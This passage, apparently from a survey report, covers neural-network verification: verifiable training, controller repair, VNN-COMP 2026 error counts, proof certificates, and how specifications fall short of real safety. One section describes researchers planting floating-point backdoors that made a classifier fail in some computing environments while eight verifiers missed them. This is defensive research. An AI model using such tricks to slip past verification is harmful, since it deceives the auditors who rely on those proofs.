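The published times also exclude the time experts spend setting up the tools. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every ARCH benchmark, and the teams behind the other tools chose by hand how to divide the starting sets. A company with a new controller would have to repeat this work or hire someone who can. NeuralSAT's developers advertise that their tool needs no tuning, and the organisers of VNN-COMP hope to reduce tuning in future competitions.

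### Training networks to be verifiable

The most effective response has been to change the network instead of the verifier. Consider two ways to compute y = x for x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x)

y = 10·ReLU(x) − 9·ReLU(x)

If the second network uses two separate units, interval arithmetic bounds its output between −9 and 10, while the first has the exact bounds of 0 and 1. Ordinary training does not favour either network, because both give the same answers. Training that includes the bounds in its objective penalises the second for its wider bounds.

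The two controllers for the ARCH navigation task, in which a robot drives around an obstacle, test this idea. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units, but the designers trained the standard controller in the usual way and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller, in 7.6 seconds.

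Sasaki and colleagues compare only how easily the two controllers can be verified, not how fast or smoothly they drive. In general, a policy that reacts less to small changes in its input also corrects errors more slowly. Near the centre line, the taxiing controller commands a speed of −x. A gentler one that commands −0.5x would react half as much to a sensor error, but it would need nine decisions instead of four to bring the aircraft from one metre to within ten centimetres of the line.

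Image classifiers provide better figures for the loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that Kaulen trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using one of the best current methods. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of these images correctly. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel scored 83.5%, and alpha-beta-CROWN could certify its answer for 66.0% of the images. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the certified share to 35.5%.

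A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified share was only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network's true share of robust answers could therefore be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and it may well be the more robust of the two. But the narrower network is better for a regulator or customer who requires proof.

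Some designers simplify the architecture as well. The transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to bound. These networks classify about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The loss of accuracy may be much smaller for a controller with a few physical inputs, since its task is usually simpler than recognising photographs, but these experiments do not measure it.

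### Repairing a controller that fails

Verification often ends with a counterexample, and the developers then have to fix the controller. Blocking the last action before the accident is usually too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller first brakes 30 metres from an obstacle, no action at that point prevents the collision, because the controller made its mistake earlier. Retraining could correct the mistake, but it changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures.

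Kresse and colleagues propose a method called ReachECO that uses the failed proof to find the right place to intervene:

1. Compute the reachable states forward until some group of them would enter an unsafe state at the next step.
2. Search for a different action from that group that has a safe continuation.
3. If none exists, go back one step and search again, now requiring a safe continuation that is one step longer.
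4. Combine the changes needed for all the failures found so far, patch the controller, and resume verification from the earliest step that the patch affects.

In the example, the search would go back until the car was more than 40 metres from the obstacle. Combining the changes can be difficult because two failures may call for different actions in the same part of the state space.

The method works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. Kresse and colleagues use a type that developers can train by gradient descent, like an ordinary network, and then run as a circuit of small lookup tables. A repair changes the action in selected cells and leaves every other cell unchanged. Earlier methods either handled one step at a time or adjusted the network's weights along individual trajectories, usually with no guarantee of finishing.

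ReachECO always finishes, and any controller it certifies is safe for the modelled plant up to the stated time limit. If it tries every permitted action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists according to its somewhat enlarged reachable sets. If it finds no repair, it returns "unknown". ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions. The guarantee covers only safety, so a repaired controller may perform worse. An ordinary ReLU network lacks the cells that ReachECO patches, so a developer who wants these guarantees has to choose a suitable type of controller from the start.

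### Benchmarks and real products

For a controller that reads a few sensors, the gap between benchmarks and products is moderate. A cruise controller, a drug pump or a collision avoidance system can use a network about as small as those in the competitions. Collins Aerospace contributed a realistic set of networks to VNN-COMP that predict how long an aircraft component will last. They have up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs, and seven tools settled all 62 instances. These networks only make predictions, so the proofs do not have to model a physical system being controlled.

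Current tools are much further from verifying policies that read camera images. One full high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million values, compared with 12 inputs for the largest ARCH controller. The VNN-COMP benchmark with the most inputs has 1.2 million, and the tools refuted all six of its specifications, so it yielded no proofs. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications for traffic-sign classifiers, although alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 36. It proved 66 of 72 specifications for a simplified object detector, but that network reads images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers had replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network.

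Researchers can avoid treating every pixel as an input by replacing the camera with a second network. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images. A generator network produces the image from the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the scene. Together, the generator and controller form a network with 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 instances. The specifications require the controller to stay close to a simpler linear model in each part of the state space, which is one part of a closed-loop proof. The results hold only for images that the generator can produce, which may not include the shadows or wet surfaces that a real camera records.

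## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A verifier is a complicated program, and its "proved" verdict can be wrong because of a bug or rounding errors in its calculations. Even a correct verdict about the network in the file may not hold for the product, because the product's code or hardware can compute slightly different values.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, the usual default in machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of the terms also matters, since 2^24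 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1 in both precisions.

This can defeat a correct proof. The brake controller from earlier computes y = a − b, which never exceeds 0.5. Suppose someone adds a term to it:

d = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24

y = a − b + ReLU(1 − d)

In exact arithmetic, d is 1, so the new term is always zero and y still stays below 0.6, as the specification requires. On a chip that uses single precision and adds from left to right, d is 0, so the new term adds 1 to every command. The braking force then lies between 1 and 1.5, which violates the specification for every input.

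Verifiers round their own calculations too. If a verifier rounded an upper limit of 0.6000000001 to 0.6, it would report a false property as proved. Some verifiers avoid this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but not all have done so. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find inputs that show two verifiers to be unsound. In 2021, other researchers designed a network to trigger numerical errors inside verifiers. When Szász and colleagues tested tools on it, the network still fooled three, all of which use an optimiser.

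Rounding outward guarantees that the limits contain the exact output, but Szász and colleagues prove that the limits may not contain the output of the deployed network. To demonstrate this, they hid backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits, using units like d above. The network classified 98.11% of images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One backdoor depended on the precision and others on the order of addition, which varies with the software library, the chip and the number of images processed together. One version scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received batches of ten.

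The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. None detected the precision backdoor or the hardest order-based backdoor, although the order-based one did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried.

These networks are sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to put a weight of 16 million next to a weight of 1. A single operation in single precision is normally wrong by at most six parts in a hundred million, so a proof with some margin will usually still hold. If engineers can show that the deployed controller's output differs from the exact one by at most 0.001, proving that the exact y stays below 0.599 guarantees that the deployed y stays below 0.6. But an auditor who doesn't trust the developer can't assume that the network hasn't been sabotaged in this way.

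Szász and colleagues expect a workable solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the deployed code always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules produces valid limits. A small controller on a single processor core could meet this condition more easily than a large network on a graphics processor. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, is another option.

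### Verifying the code instead of the network

The 2025 paper *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference between the verified model and the running program the "implementation gap". One way to close this gap is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers, which engineers already use to find bugs in industrial code, can model floating-point arithmetic as the machine performs it.

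*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rounding error that a verifier has to catch. SoftSign, a common activation function, computes x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994, because the denominator is rounded up.

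NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Whether each program meets its specification is known in advance, in some cases from trying every possible 32-bit input. Eight leading software verifiers gave correct verdicts on an average of 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. An incorrect verdict may be a false alarm rather than a false proof. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time. They had to make assumptions about functions such as tanh when they lacked explicit code for them, but supplying that code barely helped.

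Engineers therefore must choose between network verifiers, which can handle a whole controller but usually ignore its exact arithmetic, and software verifiers, which model the arithmetic but can rarely handle the whole controller. Software verifiers may improve. Most did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the benchmark's first version was released, and the main annual competition for software verifiers adopted the new version in its 2026 edition.

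### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition for network verifiers also recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
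| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The last column doesn't separate false proofs from "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample, so it's unclear how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were false proofs.

Agate's total probably makes the tool look much worse than it is. Its developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made its counterexamples invalid. Such a bug leaves real violations without valid evidence but doesn't produce false proofs. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended the tool's tests.

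A low number of recorded errors is weak evidence that a tool is sound. When nobody knows the right answer, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox had only two recorded errors, even though its "holds" verdicts rest on sampling, not proof. The penalty for a wrong verdict is 15 times the reward for a correct one, so guessing "holds" raises a tool's expected score whenever its chance of being caught is below one in sixteen.

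Some benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench contains specifications with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient search is unlikely to find. The benchmark built from 3-SAT puzzles has 100 problems whose answers are known in advance, 50 with a solution and 50 without. The vision-transformer benchmark has few problems with counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

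The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which sometimes changed the answer. Suppose the property to check is that the brake controller keeps y at or below 0.4 for every x up to 0.4. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 0.4001, which gives y = 0.4001, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

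The input must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check whether the output violates the specification. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result against tools that reported a proof. Borderline cases remain because the reference calculation also rounds its numbers.

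Users can run their own checks. ACT compares sampled runs of the network with the bounds it has computed, and any value outside them reveals a bug. Running a second verifier also helps if the two tools don't share much code. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the library that alpha-beta-CROWN is built on, so a bug in that library could affect both.

### What a proof certificate records

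Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. A proof has to account for every input and can be very long, but it can still be easy to check if each step is simple. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore has the verifier record the steps of its proof in a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

The certificate lists each split in the verifier's search, such as "unit a is on" and "unit a is off", and ends each branch with a short list of numbers that shows why no counterexample exists there. The Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear conditions, guarantees that such numbers exist. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given limits, multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them gives an obvious contradiction.

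The original brake controller shows how this works. Let s and t be the amounts by which the outputs of units a and b exceed their inputs. Neither can be negative, and s is zero when a is on. The network then consists of three equations:

a − b − y = 0

a − x − s = 0

b − x + 0.5 − t = 0

A counterexample would need y to be at least 0.6. The certificate splits on unit a and gives three multipliers for each case, one per equation:

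| Case | Multipliers | Weighted sum | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is off, so a = 0 | 1, 0, 0 | a − b − y | 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
| a is on, so s = 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 0.5 + s − t − y | 0.5 + 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

Each sum must equal zero because it adds up multiples of zero, yet its largest possible value is negative. This contradiction rules out a counterexample in either case. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

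The checker confirms that the cases cover everything, adds up the equations and checks the sign of the result. These steps don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers, and they require no division, which makes the arithmetic more stable. If rounding or a bug led the verifier to a false conclusion, the sum for some case won't be negative and the checker will reject the certificate.

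### A checker with its own proof

The original checker, written in C++ for the verifier Marabou, used floating-point arithmetic and had not been proved correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, no input satisfies the conditions for a counterexample. The proof uses the Farkas lemma for the end of each branch, then shows that no split leaves a case out.

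They chose this approach because verifying a mature network verifier directly would be close to infeasible. Handwritten proofs can also contain mistakes. Katz and colleagues' 2017 hardness proof assumed that one of its conditions forced the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues found that it did not when they built networks from logic puzzles, and they supplied a condition that does.

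The extra assurance takes time. These are the average times per problem:

| Network | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction, 137 ReLU units | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLU units | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates in the test, which excluded certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and part to simple data structures that they could improve. They switched off an optimisation in which Marabou uses the ReLU units to tighten its limits, because the Farkas lemma alone can't justify those steps.

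The theorem starts from a set of equations, so someone still has to confirm that the equations match the network. They also describe exact arithmetic. A checked certificate therefore protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not against differences between the equations and the deployed code.

### The size of certificates

Certificates can be large. Reluplex's longest ACAS Xu experiment used about 37,000 splits for each 300-unit network. A certificate for a search of that length would need about 600 multipliers per branch. At eight bytes per multiplier, it would take up about 180 megabytes, not counting other facts the verifier deduced along the way.

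Those other facts often account for much of the file. If a unit's output can't exceed 5, for example, then neither can its input, and the verifier may record thousands of such deductions before it is clear which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that cuts down on unneeded deductions by working backwards. When the verifier closes a branch, the program finds the limits used in the contradiction and the earlier facts those limits depended on, then deletes the rest. In the paper's small example, the verifier deduces that two units must be off, but the contradiction depends on only one of them.

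Their best method made certificates 37 to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88%. It added 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time. The program also saves memory by deleting facts during the search.

Another drawback, described in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), is that verifiers have to turn off any optimisation that the certificate format doesn't support. The paper presents work in progress on making certificates more compact by proving properties of an abstract version of the network and relating those proofs to the original network.

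The fastest verifiers may be able to produce certificates as well. A tool like alpha-beta-CROWN proves each case using particular slopes and split weights, which play much the same role as the Farkas multipliers. If the tool saved these values, along with the ones it used to bound each unit, a checker could repeat the calculation in exact arithmetic. Storage would be the main difficulty, because tens of thousands of cases are in progress at once. Entrants in the competition don't yet have to provide certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

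### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool that Claude Code wrote, shows why certificates are becoming more important. It combines most of the field's techniques, including linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers think may be new.

People usually judge a tool like this by examining its code and asking who wrote it and how carefully they tested it. With AI-written code, there may be no person who understands every part. But human authorship does not guarantee reliability either. The same research group's older tool, nnenum, from around 2020, had 58 recorded errors, while Vibecheck had none. The comparison is not controlled, since both tools changed during 2026, but it gives no reason to think Vibecheck is less reliable.

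If a verifier's output can be checked, it doesn't matter who wrote the code. The organisers checked each of Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the network on it, but its 1,947 proofs have no comparable check. No competing tool refuted any of the proofs, which is good evidence that they are correct for the easier problems, where other tools reached the same verdict by different methods. It is weaker evidence for the problems that few other tools could solve.

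Certificates would let reviewers check proofs without trusting the verifier, as they already can with counterexamples. If an AI agent can produce a competitive verifier in two months and rewrite parts of it overnight, reviewers can't examine every version in depth, but they could examine one small checker and use it to check the proofs from every version. This could simplify tool qualification, the process regulators use to decide how far to rely on a tool's output.

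### What the input files mean

Even a checked certificate applies only to the specification and network described in the input files. Most verifiers read the specification in the VNN-LIB language and the network in the ONNX format, which stores its weights and operations. Until recently, neither the language nor the format had a precise mathematical definition.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws in the first version of the specification language. That version had no formal grammar, so developers built tools that accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single file. The file they verified was therefore not the one they deployed. Users also could not specify whether the verifier should reason about exact or floating-point numbers.

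Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, rules for number types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Its designers formalised the whole standard in the theorem prover Agda to check that it is consistent. Whoever writes a query must now declare the type of each input and output. For the brake controller, declaring "float32" would specify single-precision arithmetic. Declaring "real" would let the verifier assume exact arithmetic, and the person writing the query would be accepting that the answer may not hold for the deployed network. Anyone who reads the query can see this assumption, although the declaration doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

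A query can also refer to two networks with the same structure but different weights. Engineers could use this to prove that a compressed or retrained network stays close to the original. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new language. Tools could read most of these versions and used the old ones for the rest.

The meaning of the network file is harder to settle, because ONNX describes its operations informally and changes with each release. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing the minimum that any network format has to define, such as its number types and the function that each model computes, and building VNN-LIB on that list. Someone still has to supply those definitions for each version of ONNX. Roy and colleagues also stress that users should record which versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB they used, which users sometimes fail to do.

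The SONNX working group is developing a version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the group's members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA. Critical Software, also a member, describes two papers from 2026. One defines network operations at two levels, as mathematics and as an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the mathematics. The other does the same for the graph that connects the operations, showing that a fixed order of execution gives a correct result.

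Together, these papers provide a verified reference implementation, which developers can use to test faster versions. Such tests can reveal differences between a product's code and the reference but can't prove there are none. A developer who wanted a proof for the deployed controller could run the reference code itself, if it were fast enough. ONNX's developers set up the working group in 2024. Roy and colleagues report that it has not yet announced a release date.

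## Why is a proved specification not the same as safety?

Even a checked proof about the exact code in a product establishes only what its specification states. A verifier cannot check directly whether a car is safe, so someone first has to express safety as a formula, a set of starting states and a plant model, and each of these can leave out something that matters on the road.

### From "do not hit the car in front" to a proof

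The ARCH competition's cruise-control benchmark is small enough to follow this translation from end to end. Sasaki and colleagues express the aim, that a car must not hit the car in front, as a distance rule:

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second has to stay at least 52 metres behind.

The controller is a network with five layers of 20 units. Every tenth of a second it reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference between their speeds, and returns an acceleration command. In the plant model, each car's acceleration a follows its command c according to

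rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where v is the car's speed. The acceleration covers most of the way to the commanded value within a second, and the last term represents air resistance.

The rest of the specification describes a single situation:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car in front | 32 to 32.2 metres per second |
| Own speed | 30 to 30.2 metres per second |
| Gap at the start | 79 to 100 metres |
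| Manoeuvre | the car in front brakes with a constant command of −2 metres per second squared |
| Duration | 5 seconds |

JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and CORA all prove that the distance rule holds throughout, in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds.

The proof is correct, but a controller that does nothing would also satisfy the specification. Suppose the network always returned zero, so that the car ignored the car in front and carried on. By the benchmark's equations, the car in front would still be moving at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds ended. Even from the closest start, the gap would then be about 67 metres, well above the 52 the rule requires. The car would break the distance rule less than two seconds later, and would hit the car in front between ten and eleven seconds after the braking began. The proof does rule out some bad controllers, such as one that keeps accelerating at 1 metre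 per second squared.

The proof also leaves out most of what makes driving dangerous:

- Sensing: the network receives the exact distance and speeds, so the radar never misjudges or misses a car.
- Other traffic: nobody cuts in, and nobody follows behind.
- Road conditions: the equations have no terms for slope or tyre grip, so a braking command works as well on ice as on a dry road.
- Harder braking: an emergency stop can be several times harder than the one in the benchmark.

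The car in front also starts out faster, so the proof does not cover a driver who is catching up with slower traffic.

### Where the translation can fail

These omissions arise at different points, and engineers need different remedies for them:

| Gap | Example from cruise control | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| From the human aim to the formula | A controller that brakes hard for no reason satisfies the distance rule | Have experts in the application review the formula |
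| From physical quantities to network inputs | Metres become scaled numbers without units | Generate the conversion automatically |
| From the plant model to the plant | The modelled brakes ignore ice | Measure the real system and add a disturbance to the model |
| From the specified domain to actual use | Drivers also approach slower cars | Widen the starting set or restrict when the system may operate |

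No verifier can check that a formula fully expresses its intended aim, because the aim, like most legal requirements, exists only in words. Differences between the model and the physical system can also be subtle. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the verification result changed with how often the controller was assumed to update its command.

Engineers state requirements in metres and seconds, but the verifier works with rescaled numbers. Networks learn best from inputs in a standard range, so software usually rescales measurements before the network reads them. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls the difficulty of connecting physical quantities to network inputs the "embedding gap".

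Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind changes by at most one unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The controller chooses a change in sideways speed, y, from the current sensor reading r and the previous reading q. Using the theorem prover Agda, the researchers proved that the car never leaves the road if the controller meets this condition:

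−1.25 < y + 2r − q < 1.25 whenever r and q are between −3.25 and 3.25

The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error.

The network, however, reads a = (r + 4)/8 and b = (q + 4)/8, which turn positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1. Substituting r = 8a − 4 and q = 8b − 4 gives the condition that the verifier has to check:

2.75 < y + 16a − 8b < 5.25 whenever a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625

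A road engineer can judge the version in metres, but would struggle to spot an error in the rescaled one. Suppose the product's software mapped the range from −5 to 5 metres onto 0 to 1 instead. A car 3 metres from the centre would then produce an input of 0.8, which corresponds to 2.4 metres on the network's scale. The proof about the network would still be correct, but the car might leave the road.

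Daggitt and colleagues argue that neither theorem provers nor network verifiers are suited to rescaling a requirement written in physical units. Vehicle, the specification language that the vancomycin researchers used, therefore does this automatically.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a related problem with yes-or-no inputs. If software stores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, requiring exactly these values forces the verifier to consider separate cases, and the computation needed grows quickly with the number of categories. Users therefore tend to allow every value in between, including ones such as 0.97 that mean nothing in the application.

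### Why no formula describes a runway

In the crosswind example, every network input corresponds to a position in metres. No formula relates a camera image to the aircraft's position alone, because a picture of a runway also depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks.

The taxiing network reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10^308 possible images, and nearly all of them are random speckle. Restricting each pixel to a range of values doesn't isolate the realistic images. If the centre line appears in the fifth column of one image and the ninth column of another, any set of pixel ranges that allows both images also allows images with two lines and images with none.

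*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the same difficulty for the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. A formula for this rule would have to cover the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign.

Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as part of the specification. If g is a network trained to recognise stop signs and f is the network that drives the car, the requirement becomes "for every input x, whenever g(x) is yes, f(x) is decelerate". A verifier can check this because it refers only to the outputs of the two networks. They recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the networks are less likely to share errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply g. But the proof does not cover stop signs that g fails to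 recognise, so someone would still have to establish by testing how reliably g recognises them.

### What pixel robustness establishes

Most research on image networks uses a simpler substitute, which is local robustness applied to pixels. Researchers take an image x₀ that a person has labelled and require that

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε

A proof of this holds even if an adversary chooses the noise. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB's developers originally designed the format for such properties.

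The difference in pixel values between two images is a poor measure of what matters to a driver or pilot. If a white line on a dark runway moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from nearly white to nearly black. The new image is much farther from the original than any small ε, although a person would hardly notice the change. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* makes a similar point about rotated images.

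Proving robustness around known images also gives little assurance about new ones. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) studied this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Unseen test images usually lay much further from the nearest training image than the closest misclassified image did. A robustness proof can't extend past a misclassified image, so the regions that a verifier could certify around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

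Their alternative defines the input set by what happens inside the network. For each digit, they list units that are on, or off, for nearly all training images of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that the network never misclassifies an input that matches the pattern. Patterns of this kind covered up to 84% of the test images. Stricter patterns exclude more mistakes but cover fewer images:

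| Share of training images that must agree on each listed unit | Test images of 0 that match (of 980) | Other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 967 | 20 |
| 99% | 775 | 1 |
| 95% | 376 | 0 |

This greatly improves coverage, but the trained network now helps define the specification. If the network has learned to treat some sevens as ones, the pattern for "one" may include them. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches their verified pattern for 1, although they present it as evidence that the labels can be imperfect.

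### Taxiing with generated images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* avoids the need for a formula by training another network to generate runway images. The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, showing the view from the wing of a small aircraft at various positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the originals, each improving in response to the other.

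The generator and controller together have only four inputs, as in the VNN-COMP taxiing benchmark, and the researchers could state a range for each. Two inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading error. The other two represent variation such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

They divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering commands for any image that the generator could produce there. They then applied standard reachability analysis, which showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, probably because they have no room to turn. When the aircraft started with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrank within 16 seconds to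 a small region near the centre line and stayed there.

These guarantees cover only images that the generator can draw, so decisions that look like technical details changed what the proof means. Cai, Fan and Bak note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that the original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values. The controller's input has only 128 values. The researchers also replaced their first generator with a smaller one that a verifier could handle. One candidate generator drew only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof that used it would not have covered any image with a dash in view, and no verifier would have detected the omission.

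The researchers rejected that candidate after inspecting its images and measuring how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. They also found that the chosen generator often produced unrealistic images when its two extra inputs were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was reasonable, but it also meant that the proof covered fewer images.

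To extend the guarantee to a real camera, engineers would need to know that every camera image lies within some distance r of an image the generator produces for the same state. A verifier could then try to cover all images within r of the generated ones. But r depends on the camera and the runway, so engineers can only estimate it from collected images. The 10,000 images in this study all came from a simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

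### Emergency braking with a better image model

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026), which shares its authors with CLIPPER, improves both the image model and the verifier. It replaces the GAN with a small network whose extra inputs represent physical quantities, such as lighting. A range for these inputs has a clear meaning, for example "any lighting between these two levels", while a range for a GAN's random inputs does not.

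They tested the method on a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and another uses the estimate and the car's true speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells:

| Image model | Verification method | Proved | Violated | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
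|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In the last row, the researchers had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the unresolved cells, and they estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Most of the violations probably don't indicate a flaw in the controller, because under the benchmark's constants even full braking can't stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

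The new image model is more faithful and easier to verify. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its colour images scored 0.823 on unseen simulated frames, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. But Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

They also changed the controller to make the proof practical. The colour benchmark's original distance estimator uses attention, which verifiers bound poorly, so they substituted a convolutional network. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each design, they proved 120 cells with the substitute and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the substitute estimated distance less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

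### Is scale or specification the tighter limit?

Researchers who build verifiers have concentrated on making them faster and able to handle larger networks. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls defining meaningful specifications "largely overlooked", and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* says that finding the right properties is among the field's hardest problems and the least discussed.

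The same question arises in a wider dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system's behaviour against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises two objections. The first is that even an AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verifiers. The second is that, even with much faster verifiers, someone would still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds therefore says of the proposed world model and specification that "you've just moved it around a bit".

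Andrew Dickson also considers modelling the main obstacle in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

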